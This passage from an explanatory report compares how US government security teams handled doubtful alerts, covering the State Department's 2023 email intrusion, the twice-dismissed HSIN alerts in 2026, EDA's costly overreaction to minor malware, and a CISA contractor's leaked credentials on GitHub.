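Most of the other victims had no such alert. State could write its rule only because it paid for a premium Microsoft licence that included the log, and the Board found that few, if any, other victims had one. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it had been breached. Microsoft initially dated the theft to 21 June, but later logs showed access from 6 June. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce but could not supply earlier records, so Commerce's analysts could not reconstruct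 what the intruders had done.

Organisations that bought the log would also have had to analyse it, and few studied its huge volume of entries in detail. But CISA later recreated most of the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. Microsoft made the enhanced logging free in July 2023 after lawmakers criticised it for charging extra, according to CIO Dive.

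### Two dismissals on the Homeland Security Information Network

The Homeland Security Information Network (HSIN) is an unclassified platform on which agencies share threat information and security plans. In summer 2026 it supported security for the football World Cup. That July, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had twice failed to recognise an attack on HSIN.

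TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* describes the breach based on an internal DHS summary. The first warnings came on 15 May. Analysts twice dismissed the activity, and the department did not declare a breach until 4 June, 20 days later. The attackers altered server files, ran malicious code through a legitimate web-server program, installed backdoors and stole files containing credentials.

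The attackers also deleted logs. An analyst who closes an alert may expect to reopen it later with the same evidence, but an intruder can remove that evidence in the meantime. In July, investigators still did not know who the attackers were or whether they had copied any data. DHS stressed that the breach involved an older, unclassified system and that the department had no indication of damage to classified networks. Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, replied that the exposure of HSIN's information was still a risk to national security.

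The published accounts do not give the alerts' wording or severity, or what the analysts checked before closing them. They also do not make clear who raised the concern. TechRadar reports that analysts dismissed the alerts, but also that analysts and automated systems flagged the activity. If a Tier 1 analyst escalated the case and a more senior colleague overruled her, retraining Tier 1 would not address the failure.

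The accounts also don't make clear whether "false positive" meant a false alarm or a benign trigger. Malicious code running through a legitimate program could easily look like a benign trigger. In that case, a call to the people who maintained the server might have settled the question, much as in the supply sergeant example.

The second dismissal seems worse than the first, but that depends on what the second alert was. A misconfigured program often sets off the same alert repeatedly, so a repeat adds little evidence of an attack. A different kind of alert on the same server would add much more, because two unrelated harmless causes seldom coincide. It also matters whether the person who closed the second alert had read a ticket calling the first a false positive, since they might have simply accepted their colleague's conclusion.

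### Similar doubts, opposite decisions

| | State Department, 2023 | HSIN, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for doubt | The activity could have been normal, and the rule had been wrong before | Not published |
| Source of the alerts | A rule that the SOC wrote itself | Automated systems of an unnamed kind |
| Evidence available | A detailed log of mailbox access | Not published; the attackers deleted some logs |
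| Outside help | CISA staff on site; Microsoft contacted the same day | Not published |
| First decision | Investigate as a moderate-level event | Dismiss as a false positive, twice |
| From first warning to confirmed breach | 4 days | 20 days |

The difference may be due to State having written its own rule. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed had most respect for alarms they had designed themselves, and the Board credits State's rules with helping it to pinpoint problems quickly. But the Board had no comparison with a centre that received the same information from a vendor's product, so the benefit could have come from the information rather than from who wrote the rule.

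Better evidence probably mattered at least as much. The State Department's analysts could use the log to find out which mailboxes someone had opened, and could connect them to a diplomatic trip because they knew what their colleagues were working on. An analyst who receives only "suspicious process on web server" has much less to investigate. It is not known whether the HSIN analysts were in that position.

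Staffing is a weaker explanation on present evidence. TechRadar reports that DHS and CISA had lost many staff over the previous year, which could have left analysts with less time for each alert or removed the people who knew the system. No published account connects the cuts to the team that handled these alerts. The Board also did not publish the size of State's SOC or the length of its queue that Friday.

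It would also help to know how often Big Yellow Taxi's earlier alerts had been wrong and whether State's SOC routinely investigated every one. If it did, the credit belongs to whoever set that policy, and the analysts on duty did not need unusually good judgement to pursue this alert.

Both centres may also have made reasonable decisions, since the threshold for escalating an alert depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. DHS could defend its first dismissal if its analysts had checked the server, found an ordinary explanation and recorded it. A dismissal based only on the alert's reputation would be harder to defend on a network that holds security plans for the World Cup.

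### A minor infection at the Economic Development Administration

The Economic Development Administration (EDA), a small agency in the Commerce Department, made the opposite mistake. On 6 December 2011, DHS told Commerce that it had detected a potential malware infection. Commerce traced the affected machines to its headquarters network and warned EDA and another agency.

EDA came to believe the infection was widespread and could spread to other parts of the department. On 24 January 2012, it asked Commerce to disconnect EDA's systems from the headquarters network. EDA lost email and web access, and its regional offices lost the databases they used. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Malware Infections on EDA's Systems Were Overstated* (2013) found no evidence of a widespread infection and no justification for the disconnection.

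Commerce's incident response team sent EDA a warning that was wrong from the start. CIO, a trade magazine, reports that the inspector general faulted the team for the incorrect first notification and for keeping poor records of its communications. The team had assigned the case to someone without the necessary experience, and the Office of Inspector General found that wrong information then circulated for months. EDA's staff were therefore judging another team's account of an alert. Analysts would be in much the same position if they read a language model's summary that had changed "potential infection" to "widespread infection".

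But EDA had time to check, since seven weeks passed between the DHS notice and the disconnection, and the destruction of equipment continued into the summer. According to Security Magazine's *False Alarm on Commerce Dept Cyber Attack Costs Almost $3 Million* (2013), the problem was common malware on six computers, which ordinary anti-virus tools could have removed. Staff did not establish how many machines were infected and disregarded early findings that this was not a large foreign attack. A contractor hired by EDA had found only minor, easily fixed infections, as CIO also reports.

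EDA nevertheless decided to destroy all its IT equipment because it feared very persistent malware and state-sponsored activity. These threats "did not exist", according to the audit, as quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce Trashes $170,000 Worth of Tech to Disinfect Imaginary Viruses* (2013). EDA stopped the destruction by 1 August 2012 only because the money ran out, which saved equipment worth more than $3 million. Officials also turned down a request for $26 million to continue the recovery, according to CNNMoney (2013).

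HuffPost's *Commerce Dept. Wasted $2.7 Million In 'Misunderstanding' Over Hacker Threat* lists desktops, printers, televisions, cameras and computer mice among more than $170,000 worth of destroyed equipment. EDA spent over $2.7 million on its response, more than half its IT budget for the year. The equipment was worth about 6% of that sum, so the false belief would have been expensive even without the destruction. Commerce eventually used shared services it already had to restore EDA's systems, which took just over five weeks.

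An EDA spokesman told CNNMoney that the agency had acted "out of an abundance of caution". Caution justified taking the notice seriously, and perhaps a short disconnection while someone counted the infected machines, but not leaving them uncounted for months. State and EDA both acted on a doubtful warning, but State's analysts spent the following days testing theirs, while EDA's staff made increasingly drastic decisions without verifying theirs.

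This case matters for defence because the most damaging error came after triage. A low threshold for investigating an alert can be sensible when an investigation takes a few hours. Disconnecting a logistics server requires much stronger evidence, and destroying it requires stronger evidence still. During the 2023 email intrusion, the NCSC had to weigh disabling the compromised system against leaving it running to learn more about the attackers. A centre can easily skip that judgement if it doesn't separate deciding whether an alert is serious from deciding how to respond.

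### Nine unanswered emails about CISA's passwords

In November 2025, a CISA contractor created a public repository called "Private-CISA" on a personal account at GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The repository eventually held 844 megabytes of files. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that the files included administrator credentials for three government cloud servers and unencrypted passwords for dozens of internal CISA systems.

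The security company GitGuardian scans GitHub for exposed passwords and automatically emails the account responsible. GitGuardian's *How We Got a CISA GitHub Leak Taken Down in 26 Hours* reports that the system had sent nine such emails about the leak by 13 May 2026. When GitGuardian's researchers examined the repository on 14 May, they suspected a hoax because file names such as "Important AWS Tokens.txt" seemed too good to be true. They changed their minds after seeing the hostnames, the personal documents and how carefully the files were organised.

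The researchers filed a report through CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, and tried personal contacts. By the next morning they had received only an automatic acknowledgement. With a weekend approaching, they asked Krebs to pass the warning on. The repository went offline later that day, 15 May.

CISA and the company agree on most of this, but published accounts conflict over who left the nine emails unanswered. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Guillaume Valadon, the GitGuardian researcher, said CISA ignored them. In GitGuardian's own timeline, the emails went to the "commit author", the person who uploaded the files. CISA's account of the lessons it learned also describes the researcher emailing the contractor before trying other routes. No account shows that anyone in CISA's SOC received the nine emails, so they are not evidence that its analysts dismissed an alert.

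The emails went to the contractor who had caused the problem and who may not have wanted to hear about it. The repository contained instructions for turning off GitHub's password scanning. It is not publicly known whether the contractor read the emails. A similar failure occurred in the weapon-system tests, where a detector correctly flagged the attackers but nobody told the users.

Valadon's later report to CISA also went through an ill-suited channel, a platform meant for flaws that affect the wider cybersecurity community, not leaks from CISA itself. CISA concedes that its reporting channels "were not well defined" and promises to simplify them. Cybersecurity Dive notes that this is awkward because CISA constantly tells other organisations how easy it is to report incidents to the agency.

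GitGuardian may overstate the importance of its nine unanswered emails when it argues that they are how "a one-day incident becomes a six-month exposure". The repository was public for six months, but the company has published only the date by which it had sent all nine emails, not the date of the first. If it sent the first in April, an immediate reply would have prevented about one month of exposure.

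CISA calls its response "swift and comprehensive" and says it took the repository and its own development environment offline, reset credentials and revoked the contractor's access. KrebsOnSecurity reports that CISA needed more than 48 hours to invalidate the cloud keys and many other credentials. Both accounts can be true, because taking the repository offline is quick, but anyone who had already copied the keys could have tried them until CISA replaced them. The agency admits that replacing them took longer than expected, and that it had to write a procedure for GitHub leaks during the incident because it had none.

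CISA found no use of the leaked credentials outside its own environments when it checked its logs. Logs are the right evidence for that claim, but CISA was investigating itself while Congress demanded answers. GitGuardian also has an interest because it sells the continuous scanning it recommends. Still, Valadon praises CISA's openness, and CISA's admissions about reporting channels and slow key replacement support his main criticisms.

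### Judging decisions by their outcome

People outside these organisations know about the alerts because something went badly wrong or, at the State Department, because the investigation uncovered espionage. Suppose analysts across government close 1,000 alerts, each with a 2% chance of being real. About 20 will be real attacks, and a few of those may reach the news. The other 980 or so will have been closed correctly, and nobody will write about them. Someone who learned about triage only from incident reports would conclude that closing a doubtful alert is nearly always a mistake.

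The same selection also makes investigating alerts look more worthwhile than it is. If State's analysts had traced the strange mailbox access to a new email application, they would have lost part of a holiday weekend and the Board would have had nothing to review. Needless investigations usually stay out of the public record unless they cost as much as EDA's. These four cases can show how a decision went right or wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often each kind of decision turns out well or badly.

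Hindsight also makes the correct reading of an alert seem more obvious than it was. Anyone reading about Big Yellow Taxi now knows that the mailboxes belonged to targets of Chinese espionage. On 16 June, the analysts had a moderate-level alert from a rule with a history of false positives. It is fairer to judge a decision by what the person knew, or could have checked, at the time. EDA's decision still looks bad by that standard, because its own contractor had found only minor infections. Nobody outside DHS can judge the HSIN dismissals this way until more details are public.

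Early accounts of an incident can point to the wrong remedy. On 6 July, TechRepublic's *DHS Confirms Breach of Homeland Security Information Network* (2026) said that the HSIN attackers had gone "undetected for weeks". The next day, Edwards (2026), in *DHS Launches Probe Into HSIN Cyber Incident*, relayed a report that dated the intrusion to between late May and early June. Within a week, DiMolfetta's article reported that DHS had detected the attack and dismissed it. This later account suggests examining how people close alerts, rather than buying a better detector as the first account implied.

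The Board's review was thorough and included interviews with 20 organisations, but one part of its timeline has Microsoft invalidating the stolen key on 24 June, two days before the company worked out that the attackers were using it. The Board's description of the alerts also relies largely on State's account of its own success.

None of these alerts is known to have come from an AI model. State's analysts built Big Yellow Taxi themselves. They also had a rule that compared mailbox activity with a baseline, which resembles anomaly detection, but the Board mentions no learned model. Accounts of the HSIN breach and published descriptions of the 2011 DHS notice to Commerce do not identify the type of system involved. GitGuardian calls its emails to the contractor automated but does not explain how its scanner recognises a password. The cases are therefore evidence of how government staff handle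 doubtful warnings, but they do not directly show whether an AI's score or summary would have changed their decisions.

Incident reviewers could reduce hindsight bias by mixing the original alert and logs with similar alerts that proved harmless, then giving them all to analysts who don't know the outcome. If eight out of ten analysts also dismissed the HSIN alerts, it would make little sense to blame the people on duty. DHS could run this test with the surviving evidence, and it could publish how many similar alerts its analysts had correctly closed that month.
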